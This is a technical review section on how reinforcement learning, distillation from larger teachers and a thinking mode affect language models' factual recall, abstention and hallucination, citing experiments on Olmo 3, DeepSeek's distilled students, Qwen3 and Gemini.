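Training a model only on mathematics does not always narrow its abilities. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found that models trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning also improved on other kinds of task, while those trained with supervised fine-tuning generally did not. The other tasks included conversation and following instructions, which do not test knowledge of obscure facts.

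The published scores for Olmo 3 show what happened to recall at each stage of training a complete reasoning model. The developers first fine-tuned the model on reasoning traces, then trained it to prefer the better of two responses, and finally used reinforcement learning on mathematics, code, instruction-following and general conversation. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives these accuracies, with the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) as a measure of reasoning:

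| Stage | PopQA, 7B | AIME, 7B | PopQA, 32B | AIME, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on traces | 20.8 | 57.6 | 33.1 | 66.2 |
| Preference training | 24.7 | 62.7 | 37.0 | 70.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 23.7 | 64.6 | 31.9 | 72.5 |
| Three times as much reinforcement learning | – | – | 30.9 | 78.1 |

Reinforcement learning made both models better at mathematics and worse at PopQA. The larger model lost 5.1 points of recall and the smaller one only 1.0, the reverse of what happened when DeepSeek distilled Llama. PopQA scores typically varied by less than 0.2 points between repeated tests, so the losses are not just measurement noise. But reinforcement learning was run only once on each model, and another run might turn out differently.

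These figures come close to meeting a standard that Yu and colleagues set for showing that reasoning costs factual reliability. A single change in training, made to the same starting model, must produce both

Δ*R* > *δ_R* and Δ*F* < −*δ_F*

where Δ*R* is the change in reasoning ability, Δ*F* is the change in factual reliability, and the two *δ* values are the smallest changes that matter, fixed in advance. The result must also be statistically secure. They checked 58 sources and found none that met the standard, but they point out that this leaves the question open and does not show that there is no harm. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage moved both scores in the required directions. But nobody had fixed the thresholds beforehand, and lower PopQA accuracy could again mean either more false answers or more abstentions.

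Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers probably leads models to answer questions they should decline. Whether it also lowers recall seems to depend on what else the training includes. To separate the two effects, Yu and colleagues propose training copies of one model that differ only in their reward, repeating each run several times, and counting false answers, useful answers and needless abstentions on the same questions.

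## What does a student model learn from a larger model's reasoning?

DeepSeek trained its distilled models only to imitate text, without reinforcement learning, so rewards for right answers can't directly explain why these models abstain less. One explanation for their false answers is that a student learns its teacher's confident way of answering without the knowledge behind it. For example, a large teacher answers a question about a minor engineer because it has stored the facts, and the student learns to answer such questions whether or not it has stored them too.

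### How DeepSeek made the distilled models

DeepSeek fine-tuned six existing models on 804,745 samples. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* describes the process:

1. An early version of R1, taken after its first round of reinforcement learning, wrote several responses to each reasoning problem.
2. DeepSeek kept only the responses with correct answers. Fixed rules checked some of them, and V3 compared others with a reference answer. DeepSeek also removed traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code.
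3. For factual questions and other general tasks, DeepSeek reused part of V3's fine-tuning data. For some of these tasks, V3 also wrote a reasoning trace to go before the answer.
4. Each student went through the whole set two or three times.

The last column below multiplies the number of samples by their average length, to show how much of the text each subject supplied.

| Subject | Samples | Average tokens | Share of text |
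|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 | 56% |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 | 36% |
| Science | 10,124 | 4,929 | 1% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 1% |
| General, including factual questions | 177,812 | 1,420 | 6% |

The students therefore saw little text about obscure facts and a great deal of text in which a long search ends in a definite answer. Step 2 should have removed any abstentions from the reasoning samples, which make up 78% of the total, because "I don't know" would not match a reference answer. DeepSeek does not report how many of the general samples are abstentions.

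The finished R1 was not the students' main teacher. If they learned to answer factual questions readily, that could have come from V3's data.

DeepSeek also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter student with an initial learning rate five times as high as the 70-billion-parameter student's. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the parameters, so differences between small and large students may partly be due to this setting.

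### Why copying could teach a model to guess

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the student to minimise a quantity called the loss:

loss = −Σ ln *p*(next token in the teacher's text | question and preceding tokens)

Here *p* is the probability that the student gives to the token the teacher wrote. Suppose the teacher wrote that an engineer was born in 1908, and the student gives "1908" a probability of 1%. If the year is one token, it adds 4.6 to the loss. Raising the probability to 50% would cut that to 0.7. Moving probability to "I don't know" would not lower the loss, because the teacher wrote something else. The formula does not account for whether the student knew the date beforehand.

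The student can reduce this loss by memorising the date. It can also learn that a definite year comes next in this kind of sentence, and that pattern would carry over to questions about people whose dates it has not memorised.

A toy calculation shows how much damage the habit could do. Suppose a teacher model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions, answers those correctly and abstains on the other 40. Its student knows the answers to only 15 of those 60.

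| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Student that answers the same questions as its teacher | 15 | 45 | 40 |
| Student that answers only what it knows | 15 | 0 | 85 |

Both students have the same knowledge and accuracy. The one that copied the teacher's choice of which questions to answer gives 45 wrong answers, while the one that copied the rule behind that choice, to answer only when it knows the answer, gives none. The teacher in this example never guesses, but its abstentions reflect the limits of its own knowledge rather than the student's, so a careful teacher is not enough to prevent the student's wrong answers.

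The number of wrong answers is the number of questions the teacher attempts minus the number of facts the student knows. A student that knew 50 of the facts would give only 10 wrong answers. If the teacher attempted all 100 questions, the student in the table would give 85 wrong answers. The risk is therefore greatest when a very small student learns from a very large teacher.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, prove a related result. If a teacher has helpful information that the student lacks, the teacher's success rate is on average higher than the student's:

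E[*μ_T* − *μ*] > 0

Here *μ_T* is the teacher's chance of success on a question and *μ* is the student's. The teacher succeeds 100% of the time on the 60 questions in the toy example and the student 25%, so a student that copied the teacher's confidence would be overconfident by 75 percentage points. In the paper, the teacher is the same model as the student, with extra material in its prompt, such as a correct solution. Applying the result to a larger teacher with more stored facts is an inference, though a natural one.

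### A manner of answering can transfer without the knowledge

Researchers noticed this pattern before reasoning models existed. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's responses. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's responses as at least as good as ChatGPT's.

The imitation models learned ChatGPT's style. GPT-4 judged 57% of the responses from Meta's LLaMA model to be authoritative in tone before training and 99% after training on 20 million tokens of imitation data, about the same as ChatGPT's 98%. When asked how one machine-learning method improves on another, an imitation model produced a tidy list of differences like ChatGPT's, but its content was completely wrong.

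Factual accuracy moved in the opposite direction. The table shows the percentage of Natural Questions answered correctly. The broad data was mostly conversations that users had shared online, and the targeted data was about 6,000 short factual questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote.

| Model | No imitation | Broad data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |
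| ChatGPT | 31 | – | – |

False answers may not explain all of the fall in scores after training on broad data. The test required an exact match with a reference answer, and Gudibande and colleagues suspect that a conversational style does poorly on such tests. The gains from targeted data also show that copying a stronger model's factual answers does not always hurt. A few thousand examples were too few to cover the test questions, so they probably taught the models to produce facts they had already learned.

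DeepSeek's students show a similar gap between skill and knowledge. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen student solved 69.7% of the problems on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, not far below R1's 79.8%. But in Yao and colleagues' tests on SimpleQA, it scored 5.2%, barely above its starting model and far below R1's 28.5%.

A study of reasoning traces from October 2026 separates manner from content more directly. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, had Qwen3-4B write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 competition mathematics problems. They sorted the results into 22,222 solutions with correct answers and 25,778 with wrong ones, and trained separate copies of four small models on each group. These are the students' average scores on five mathematics tests, in percentages, with the standard loss:

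| Student | Before training | Trained on correct solutions | Trained on wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9 | 26.5 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1 | 42.8 | 43.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1 | 39.2 | 38.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5 | 29.2 | 26.7 |

Across these students and two versions of the loss, training on wrong solutions gave 97.7% of the accuracy of training on correct ones. The students did not simply memorise the wrong answers. Qwen3-4B-Base was trained only on wrong solutions to its training problems, and its accuracy on those same problems still rose by 21.5 points, to 34.6%.

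The variety of problems also mattered little. Training on 500 problems worked about as well as training on 16,000 when the amount of text was roughly the same. Larger student models improved almost as much from a few hundred problems they could already solve as from 3,000 random ones. Yu, Liang and colleagues conclude that distillation mainly teaches a model to organise what it already knows into long, structured reasoning.

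Many of the wrong solutions were nearly right, however. In one, the model correctly noted that most terms in a long product cancel, but it started counting at 2 instead of 1 and got the wrong total. Complete nonsense might teach a student model much less. The students were also tested on mathematics, science, code and multiple-choice general knowledge, and none of these tests measured how often a model abstains or recalls an obscure name. The study therefore shows that a way of reasoning can transfer even when the content is wrong, but not that a readiness to invent facts, such as birth dates, transfers with it.

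### Training on facts the student lacks

Copying the teacher's text may do a different kind of harm if it contains facts the student has never stored. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran the standard experiment on this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using Google's PaLM 2-S. They first asked the model each question 170 times, varying the examples in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other facts.

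The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, but learning them made it worse at recalling everything else. A simple formula fitted its accuracy, in percentages, well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × *K* − 8.3 × *U*

Here *K* is the share of the training set made up of known facts the model had learned to answer, and *U* is the same share for unknown facts. The harm spread to unrelated subjects. For example, learning the locations of unfamiliar places could lead to false answers about who founded a company.

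In the most extreme case, every training fact was unknown to the model. After 50 passes through the data, the model correctly answered only 55.8% of the test questions it had reliably answered before fine-tuning, compared with 95.6% at the best stopping point, after 5 to 10 passes.

That difference makes this harm less likely in DeepSeek's students, which went through their data only two or three times. At the best stopping point, PaLM had learned few of the unknown facts, and removing them from the training set made almost no difference. The number of passes is only a rough guide, because the models, data and learning rates differed. Still, with so few passes and so little factual text, DeepSeek's students probably did not memorise enough new facts for this to be the main cause of their errors.

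Filtering the training data by what the student knows did help when training ran longer. Without the unknown facts, 50 passes did little damage. But a filter that was too strict was less effective. Training only on facts the model always got right gave 40.5% accuracy, compared with 43.6% for facts it got right some of the time.

Gekhman and colleagues also tested a rule similar to the one in the toy calculation. In a training set with equal numbers of known and unknown facts, they replaced the answers for the unknown facts with "I don't know". The table shows their results, converted to outcomes per 100 test questions.

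| Answer to unknown facts in training | Passes | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 5 to 10 | 43 | 57 | 0 |
| The correct answer | 50 | 39 | 61 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 5 to 10 | 36 | 22 | 41 |
| "I don't know" | 50 | 34 | 21 | 44 |

At the best stopping point, the new labels removed about 35 wrong answers but also 7 right ones. This is good evidence that a model can learn to abstain at the limits of its own knowledge if the training examples reflect those limits, which a larger teacher's answers do not. The experiment used one model and short answers without reasoning, so it does not show how well the same labels would work inside long reasoning traces.

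According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), Kang and colleagues (2024) found that a fine-tuned model imitates the responses its training examples gave to unfamiliar questions. If those responses were confident, the model also answers unfamiliar questions confidently, which may help explain why the labels matter so much. The 2025 paper also describes evidence that after a model learns new facts, it is more likely to give the answers it learned even in irrelevant contexts.

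Distillation could easily create such examples, because the teacher produces one whenever it confidently answers a question the student can't. We still have to infer either that DeepSeek's general samples contained enough of these examples to matter, or that the habit of always finishing a mathematics problem carries over to questions about people.

### Training on the student's own writing

Developers can avoid some of this mismatch with on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own drafts and is trained to match the teacher's probabilities on them, as in the second phase of Qwen3's training. Because the drafts draw on the student's stored knowledge, this should put less pressure on it to reproduce facts it has never seen.

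Two results suggest that fine-tuning a model on text it wrote itself is safer for factual accuracy. Lin and colleagues (2024), cited by Gekhman and colleagues, fine-tuned a model on text from a pretrained model and on text from a version that could look things up. The second kind made the model less factual, probably because it introduced unfamiliar facts. In the recall experiment by Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues, fine-tuning on fresh answers from the model itself worked far better than fine-tuning on a fixed set. Neither experiment involved a larger teacher correcting a student's drafts.

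A teacher's training signal may favour a student's wrong answers to factual questions over its right ones. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (Zhan, Jing and colleagues, 2026) compared right and wrong attempts by Qwen3-1.7B at the same questions. With Qwen3-32B as the teacher, the signal favoured the wrong attempt on about 35% of questions in a mathematics set and about 66% in SuperGPQA, a broad test of knowledge. With a smaller teacher, Qwen3-8B, the SuperGPQA figure was slightly lower, at 60%. On-policy distillation could therefore push a student towards false answers even when its own draft was right.

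Distillation can also leave the student overconfident. Zhang, Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on science questions with an on-policy method in which the teacher could see a worked example. Accuracy rose from 31% to 49%, and the model's average stated confidence rose from 90% to 97%. Because accuracy rose faster, the gap between the two narrowed from 59 points to 48, but the model remained heavily overconfident.

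The researchers then changed only the source of the confidence figure. They had the student attempt each training question several times and trained it to state its own success rate on that question as its confidence. Average confidence fell to 38% while accuracy stayed at about 50%, so the student became somewhat underconfident. Because the researchers could set the reasoning and confidence targets separately, the student could copy a better-informed teacher's reasoning without copying its certainty.

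Qwen3-14B fits this pattern. It lost little accuracy in Yao and colleagues' tests but became much worse calibrated. A single model is weak evidence, though, especially because Alibaba also trained it on fixed text from a teacher.

On-policy distillation can also be designed to teach caution. In *Only Say What You Know* (2026), the student includes judgements of reliability in its reasoning before it answers, and a stronger teacher guides it token by token. This lets the teacher correct the student's own misjudgements. But the guidance comes from the teacher's probabilities, so it could still reflect the teacher's knowledge rather than the student's unless it is tied to the student's own success rate.

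### Does a student answer as often as its teacher?

The hypothesis predicts that a student's attempt rate will follow its teacher's, even on facts that only the teacher knows. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a review of research on models that carry out multi-step tasks, concludes that the transfer of calibration to smaller students "remains largely untested". It also warns that a confidence estimate fitted to the teacher will be too optimistic wherever the teacher can handle a task and the student can't, as happens in the toy calculation.

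Students can copy refusals. Gudibande and colleagues found that models trained to imitate ChatGPT produced less toxic text as they trained on more of its responses, because they learned to decline offensive prompts as ChatGPT did. A model can recognise an offensive prompt from its wording, but the wording of a question about an engineer's birth year doesn't show whether a particular model has stored the answer. Declining a question because the answer is unknown should therefore be much harder for a student to copy correctly.

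Kirichenko and colleagues found that DeepSeek's distilled Llama 70B abstained less than the chat model it started from. This fits the hypothesis that a student's attempt rate moves towards its teacher's, but a student could also abstain less simply because its training samples contained almost no abstentions, whichever teacher wrote them.

Zhan and colleagues propose a full chain of causes in which reinforcement learning encourages a teacher to guess, distillation passes this overconfidence to the student, and the student then invents facts. They base this on reading failed responses, with help from another language model, and did not test the links separately. The students were also unusual, because the researchers had deliberately altered the teachers to make them hard to learn from.

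Those altered teachers show that a teacher's accuracy is a poor guide to what its student will learn. One version of Gemma 3 12B scored 79.1% on a test of common sense, and its 4-billion-parameter student fell from 68.9% to 27.6%. Another version scored 80.4%, and its student rose to 71.0%. Some students also picked up the habit of checking their answers without learning to check reliably. They reached the right answer, wrote "Wait, let me verify" and switched to a wrong one. Given the same partial reasoning, the teacher kept the right answer 89% to 95% of the time.

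A direct test of whether a student inherits its teacher's confidence would need two teachers with the same knowledge but different readiness to answer. One model could serve as both if given different instructions. In Kalai and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5-mini attempted about 37% of SimpleQA questions, and nearly 99% when told to guess. Researchers could have such a model write traces under both instructions, train a copy of a small student on each set, and compare how often the copies attempt new questions that the student could not answer before training. If the rates were equal, inherited confidence could not explain the student's false answers.

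## Does thinking before answering help a model recall facts?

Reasoning models differ from ordinary ones in both their training and their use of thinking before answering, so comparing the two kinds of model tests both differences at once. Some recent models let the user switch thinking off, which separates the effect of thinking from that of training. Both modes use the same parameters, so the model's size and stored knowledge don't change, and any difference in the answers comes from how the model responds.

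Turning thinking off in Alibaba's Qwen3 models changes only the prompt. The software puts an empty reasoning block after the question, which is meant to make the model go straight to its answer. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) found that, with thinking off, the six models tested usually gave a bare answer to yes-or-no questions but often still wrote some reasoning for open-ended ones. Most factual questions are open-ended, so comparing results with thinking on and off may understate the effect of thinking.

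### Recall with thinking on and off

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) compared answers given with and without thinking first in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in Qwen3-32B. It used SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 questions from EntityQuestions, a dataset built from templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?" Nearly all the questions ask for a single fact, so they require little reasoning.

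The researchers sampled up to 100 answers to each question and measured pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* answers is right. If *c* of *n* sampled answers are right, the standard estimate is

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. A model that answers correctly in 2 of 100 samples has a pass@1 of 2% and a pass@10 of about 19%. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Higher values of *k* show whether the model can reach the right answer at all, which is little help to a user who sees only one answer.

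Thinking raised pass@*k* for all three models on both tests, and the gain often grew with *k*. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified, pass@*k* nearly doubled at some values of *k*. The researchers found no sign that thinking helped more on the SimpleQA Verified questions that need reasoning or more than one step, though there are too few of these questions to rule out a difference.

Some of the gain may come from the model answering more often, because pass@*k* counts an abstention as a miss. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on over 58% of questions with thinking off. Thinking might also make a model's guesses more varied, which would make 100 attempts more likely to include the right year by luck.

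Luck probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. In the WikiProfile experiments, Calderon and colleagues found that when a model tried the same question repeatedly, thinking increased the share of attempts it got right, which more varied guessing would not do. Thinking also helped most where direct recall was weakest. It improved Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points on rare facts and 11.3 points on popular ones.

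### Extra computation

One possible explanation is that thinking gives the model more computation before it answers. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, and later tokens can build on the results, so even meaningless text before the answer adds computation the model can use.

Gekhman and colleagues replaced each of Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning traces with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, then had the model answer. With this filler, accuracy rose from 20.6% with thinking off to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions.

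The researchers wrote "Let me think." only once to check whether training had made the model better in thinking mode, whatever the trace contains. The model did worse than with the full-length filler, so the extra length helped, though only up to about 2,000 tokens on SimpleQA Verified.

With its own traces, the model scored 27.9% and 56.9% on slightly smaller versions of the two tests. Meaningless filler therefore seems to provide most of the improvement when the model gives a single answer. Gekhman and colleagues attribute most of the benefit of thinking to the content of the traces, but that conclusion is based on pass@*k* over many samples, where filler clearly helped less than the traces did.

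In one of their examples, the model was asked when Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. It answered 2019 with thinking off and 2018, the correct year, with thinking on. Its trace only restated the question and planned a web search that it could not carry out. Filler of the same length also produced 2018. The answer without thinking was only a year off, so this success could be luck.

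### Related facts as a route to the answer

The reasoning traces rarely contained step-by-step deductions, but they often mentioned facts related to the question. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that recalling these facts makes the answer easier to retrieve, much as thinking of one concept reminds people of related ones. They call this "factual priming".

They used a language model to extract the facts from each of Gemini 2.5 Flash's traces. They then removed any facts that repeated the question or linked it to either the correct answer or the one Gemini had given, and gave the rest back to Gemini as extra context, with thinking off.

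One question asks who was the 10th king of Nepal. With thinking off, the model answered Jitari Malla. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. The researchers then gave the model that list without the statement that Birendra was the 10th king, and it answered correctly with thinking off. When they gave it meaningless text of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

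In both tests, the extracted facts helped much more than meaningless text of equal length. On EntityQuestions, the short list of facts worked as well as the full trace. Some of the remaining facts still mentioned the correct name in another context, which could have revealed the answer. But the list still helped more than the meaningless text after the researchers removed every fact that mentioned the name.

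These experiments used only Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose size Google does not disclose. The smallest model of known size in the whole study has 32 billion parameters, so the study provides little evidence about small reasoning models.

There is some evidence of priming in smaller models. *From Storage to Access* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has no reasoning training. Having the model recite relevant knowledge before answering, a method called RECITE, raised its accuracy from 51.6% to 57.4% on TriviaQA and from 28.7% to 34.8% on Natural Questions. Asking it to reason step by step did not help, and it scored 51.2% and 28.3%. This suggests that the content of what a model writes before answering matters in a small model too. However, every prompt also included up to ten retrieved facts, none of which contained the answer, so the model was not working from stored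 knowledge alone.

A separate experiment suggests that recall often fails at the first token of the answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models, ranging from 270 million to 72 billion parameters, the first token of the correct answer and let them finish it. For 13 of the models, this corrected 40% to 50% of the errors on answers longer than one token. The share was lower for the three weakest models, which all had a billion parameters or fewer.

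The first token reveals part of the answer, so a corrected error does not prove that the model had stored the fact. But the models also solved most of these questions when they reasoned over several attempts. A model that answers directly must choose its first token immediately, whereas thinking lets it try several names first.

### When the recalled facts are false

A model that primes itself with related facts may invent some of them. Gekhman and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search to check each fact in the 100 traces for each question. They called a trace "clean" if all its facts were correct and "hallucinated" if at least one was false. They left out traces that had no facts or had facts they could not verify.

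On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of clean traces led to a right answer, compared with 26.4% of those containing hallucinations. The gap was larger on EntityQuestions, where the rates were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Question difficulty could explain much of this, because a model that knows little about a subject will tend to get both the related facts and the answer wrong. The researchers therefore compared clean and hallucinated traces for the same question. They kept only questions with at least ten traces of each kind and a mix of right and wrong answers. They plotted each question's success rate with hallucinated traces against its rate with clean ones. If false facts made no difference, the points should scatter around a line with a slope of 1. The fitted slopes were 0.84 on SimpleQA Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions.

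Those slopes are weak evidence because random error in the clean-trace rates flattens the line. Suppose false facts had no effect, the true success rates were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and each question had only ten clean traces. The expected slope would then be about 0.83 rather than 1. Many questions probably had more than ten clean traces, which would reduce the distortion. Even so, a better measure would have been the gap in success rate between clean traces and traces with false facts on the same question, averaged across questions.

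Another of the study's results gives a better idea of the effect's size. The researchers calculated the accuracy they would get by choosing only certain traces for each question:

| Traces used | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9 | 56.9 |
| Those that mention facts | 30.2 | 58.4 |
| Those whose facts are all correct | 31.3 | 59.8 |

Among traces that mention facts, keeping only those whose facts are correct raises accuracy by just 1.1 and 1.4 points. The middle row also includes these clean traces, so the gap between clean and hallucinated traces must be wider than that. Still, most of the 15-point gap on SimpleQA Verified probably comes from differences between questions. Selecting traces this way also requires a web search for every fact, and a system that can search could look up the answer instead.

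Even a reliable gap within each question would not show that false facts cause wrong answers. A model may confuse two people with similar names on one attempt, and that confusion could produce both the false fact and the wrong answer. Or the model may already favour a wrong answer and produce false facts that fit it. The fact checker was also told to mark a fact as incorrect if it found no evidence either way, so some facts marked incorrect may be true.

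The paper's abstract nevertheless states that false facts in the trace make a false answer more likely. Gekhman and Herzig (2026) also write in *Thinking to recall*, a later summary for general readers, that such facts "degrade performance". Both claims are stronger than these comparisons support.

A causal test would insert false facts into traces and check whether the answers changed. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) did this in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* with nine reasoning models, including models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters distilled from R1. They took mathematics, science and logic problems that every model had solved, added a false statement or another disruption to each model's own trace, and let the model continue. The models usually still reached the right answer, and larger models did so more reliably.

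That result may not carry over to factual recall. A model can check a false claim about a two-digit number by doing the arithmetic, but if it has invented an engineer's birthplace, nothing in the question will reveal the mistake.

### Answers gained and lost

Thinking can raise a model's overall accuracy even if it makes the model miss some questions it would otherwise answer correctly. In *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters each TriviaQA question with thinking off and on. They counted the correct answers gained and lost when thinking was on. The figures below are percentages of all questions, except in the last column, which gives lost answers as a share of the answers that were correct with thinking off.

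| Model | Wrong both ways | Gained by thinking | Lost by thinking | Right both ways | Net gain | Correct direct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 62.98 | 12.32 | 5.38 | 19.32 | 6.94 | 22 |
| 4B | 48.06 | 12.15 | 5.83 | 33.96 | 6.32 | 15 |
| 8B | 36.08 | 11.74 | 7.50 | 44.68 | 4.24 | 14 |
| 14B | 30.43 | 10.45 | 6.75 | 52.36 | 3.70 | 11 |
| 32B | 28.60 | 10.22 | 6.27 | 54.92 | 3.95 | 10 |

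Every model did better with thinking, and the smallest gained the most. But thinking also changed 22% of the 1.7B model's correct direct answers from right to wrong, compared with 10% of the 32B model's. The 1.7B model still improved overall because it had so many wrong answers to correct, although it corrected only 16% of them, compared with 26% for the 32B model.

On PopQA, which includes more obscure subjects, thinking corrected 4.09% of the smallest model's answers and spoiled 4.10%, so the model gained nothing overall. For the 32B model, thinking corrected 7.10% and spoiled 4.42%. In grade-school mathematics, it spoiled at most 1.84% of any model's answers.

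When a model answered correctly with thinking off but incorrectly with thinking on, its reasoning trace often contained phrases such as "But wait" and "Hmm, not sure". For example, one model correctly answered that Australia administers Christmas Island with thinking off, but with thinking on it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom.

Some of these changes would happen even if thinking had no effect, because a model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose it has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, with or without thinking. A quarter of the time, its direct answer will be right and its answer with thinking will be wrong, and the reverse will happen equally often. If a fifth of the test were questions like this, chance alone would produce losses of 5%, close to the 1.7B model's 5.38%. But chance would produce equal gains, so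 it cannot explain the net improvement.

Running the same mode twice would show how many answers change by chance, but neither the main results nor the appendix includes that comparison. The appendix does describe repeated runs that are a partial substitute. To choose training questions, Wang and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B six times in each mode on 76,523 TriviaQA questions. They kept the questions it answered correctly every time with thinking and never without, and those where direct answering produced at least five more correct answers than thinking.

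This left 5,660 questions, or 7.4%. If thinking made no difference, splits this lopsided should occur on at most about 0.3% of questions, so thinking does affect some of them. But in the single-run comparison, 18% of the 4B model's answers changed between right and wrong. The strict filter misses weaker effects, so the share of those changes due to chance remains unknown. The researchers do not report on how many of the 5,660 questions each mode did better.

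They call the lost answers "thinking-induced hallucination", but their grading counts abstentions as wrong. Some of the lost answers could therefore be questions where the model said "I don't know" after thinking, and some of the gains could be questions it had declined to answer without thinking.

### A distilled model gains very little

In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) tested one of DeepSeek's distilled models. They turned thinking off by forcing an empty reasoning block. The table shows percentage accuracy, first without thinking and then with it. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems.

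| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 11.8 → 12.7 | 6.8 → 7.4 | 65.5 → 64.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 41.4 → 55.1 | 23.1 → 28.0 | 71.6 → 85.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 45.2 → 60.1 | 24.6 → 30.7 | 25.9 → 80.9 |

The two larger models gained 14 to 15 points on TriviaQA, while the distilled model gained less than one. Size alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because Qwen3-1.7B is only slightly larger than the distilled model and gained 7 points. The distilled model was built from a math model, which may have stored few of the facts.

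Another possible explanation is that the distilled model ignored the empty thinking block and wrote its reasoning in the answer. It did no better on MATH with thinking than without it, which is odd for a model trained to reason. If it also reasoned in its answers to trivia questions, this comparison would understate how much thinking helps it.

### Training a model to think better about facts

Wang and colleagues tried to reduce the losses with MARGO, a reinforcement learning method that trains models to do better than their own direct answers. The model attempts each question eight times, six with thinking and two without. A right answer earns 1 point and any other response loses 1, apart from a small bonus for correct formatting. The weight of each attempt depends on how its reward compares with the group's average, as in DeepSeek's training of R1.

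For attempts with thinking, the average weight before scaling works out as

weight = (*R* − *μ_T*) + (1 − *α*)(*μ_T* − *μ_N*)

*R* is the attempt's reward, *μ_T* and *μ_N* are the average rewards with and without thinking, and *α* is the share of attempts that use thinking, which is 0.75 here. The first term compares the attempt with other attempts that used thinking. The second term lowers the attempt's weight if thinking does worse than direct answering on that question, and raises it if thinking does better.

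Suppose all six attempts with thinking are wrong and both direct answers are right. If the group contained only the six attempts with thinking, every reward would equal the average, so the model would learn nothing. In the mixed group, the average reward is −0.5. Each wrong attempt gets a weight of −0.5 before scaling and each direct answer gets +1.5, so training discourages the reasoning that led to the wrong answers.

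The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on the TriviaQA questions where the two modes differed most. The table shows the models' percentage accuracy with thinking on. The middle column for each model shows ordinary reinforcement learning on the same questions, using only attempts with thinking.

| Test | 4B, before | 4B, ordinary | 4B, MARGO | 8B, before | 8B, ordinary | 8B, MARGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
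| TriviaQA | 46.1 | 47.4 | 49.1 | 56.4 | 56.9 | 58.0 |
| Natural Questions | 32.9 | 33.8 | 34.8 | 39.9 | 40.7 | 42.2 |
| PopQA | 19.1 | 19.2 | 20.5 | 23.7 | 23.9 | 25.2 |
| SimpleQA | 4.0 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 4.1 | 4.1 | 10.0 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 9.0 |

On the first three tests, MARGO beat ordinary reinforcement learning by about 1 to 2 points. It also reduced how often thinking overturned the 4B model's correct direct answers, and neither model got worse at mathematics. The gains depended on the choice of training questions. After training on randomly chosen TriviaQA questions, the 4B model did hardly better than before training.

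The large gains on SimpleQA Verified are hard to explain. The 8B model gave about 44 more right answers on that test's 1,000 questions, but only about 34 more on the full SimpleQA, which includes those questions. Differences in reference answers or random variation might explain some of this, but the smaller gains on the other tests are more reliable.

Wang and colleagues also trained a classifier to decide from the question alone whether the 4B model should think. With the classifier, the model averaged 21.5% across six tests, below the 22.8% it scored by always thinking. It is apparently hard to tell from a question whether thinking will help.

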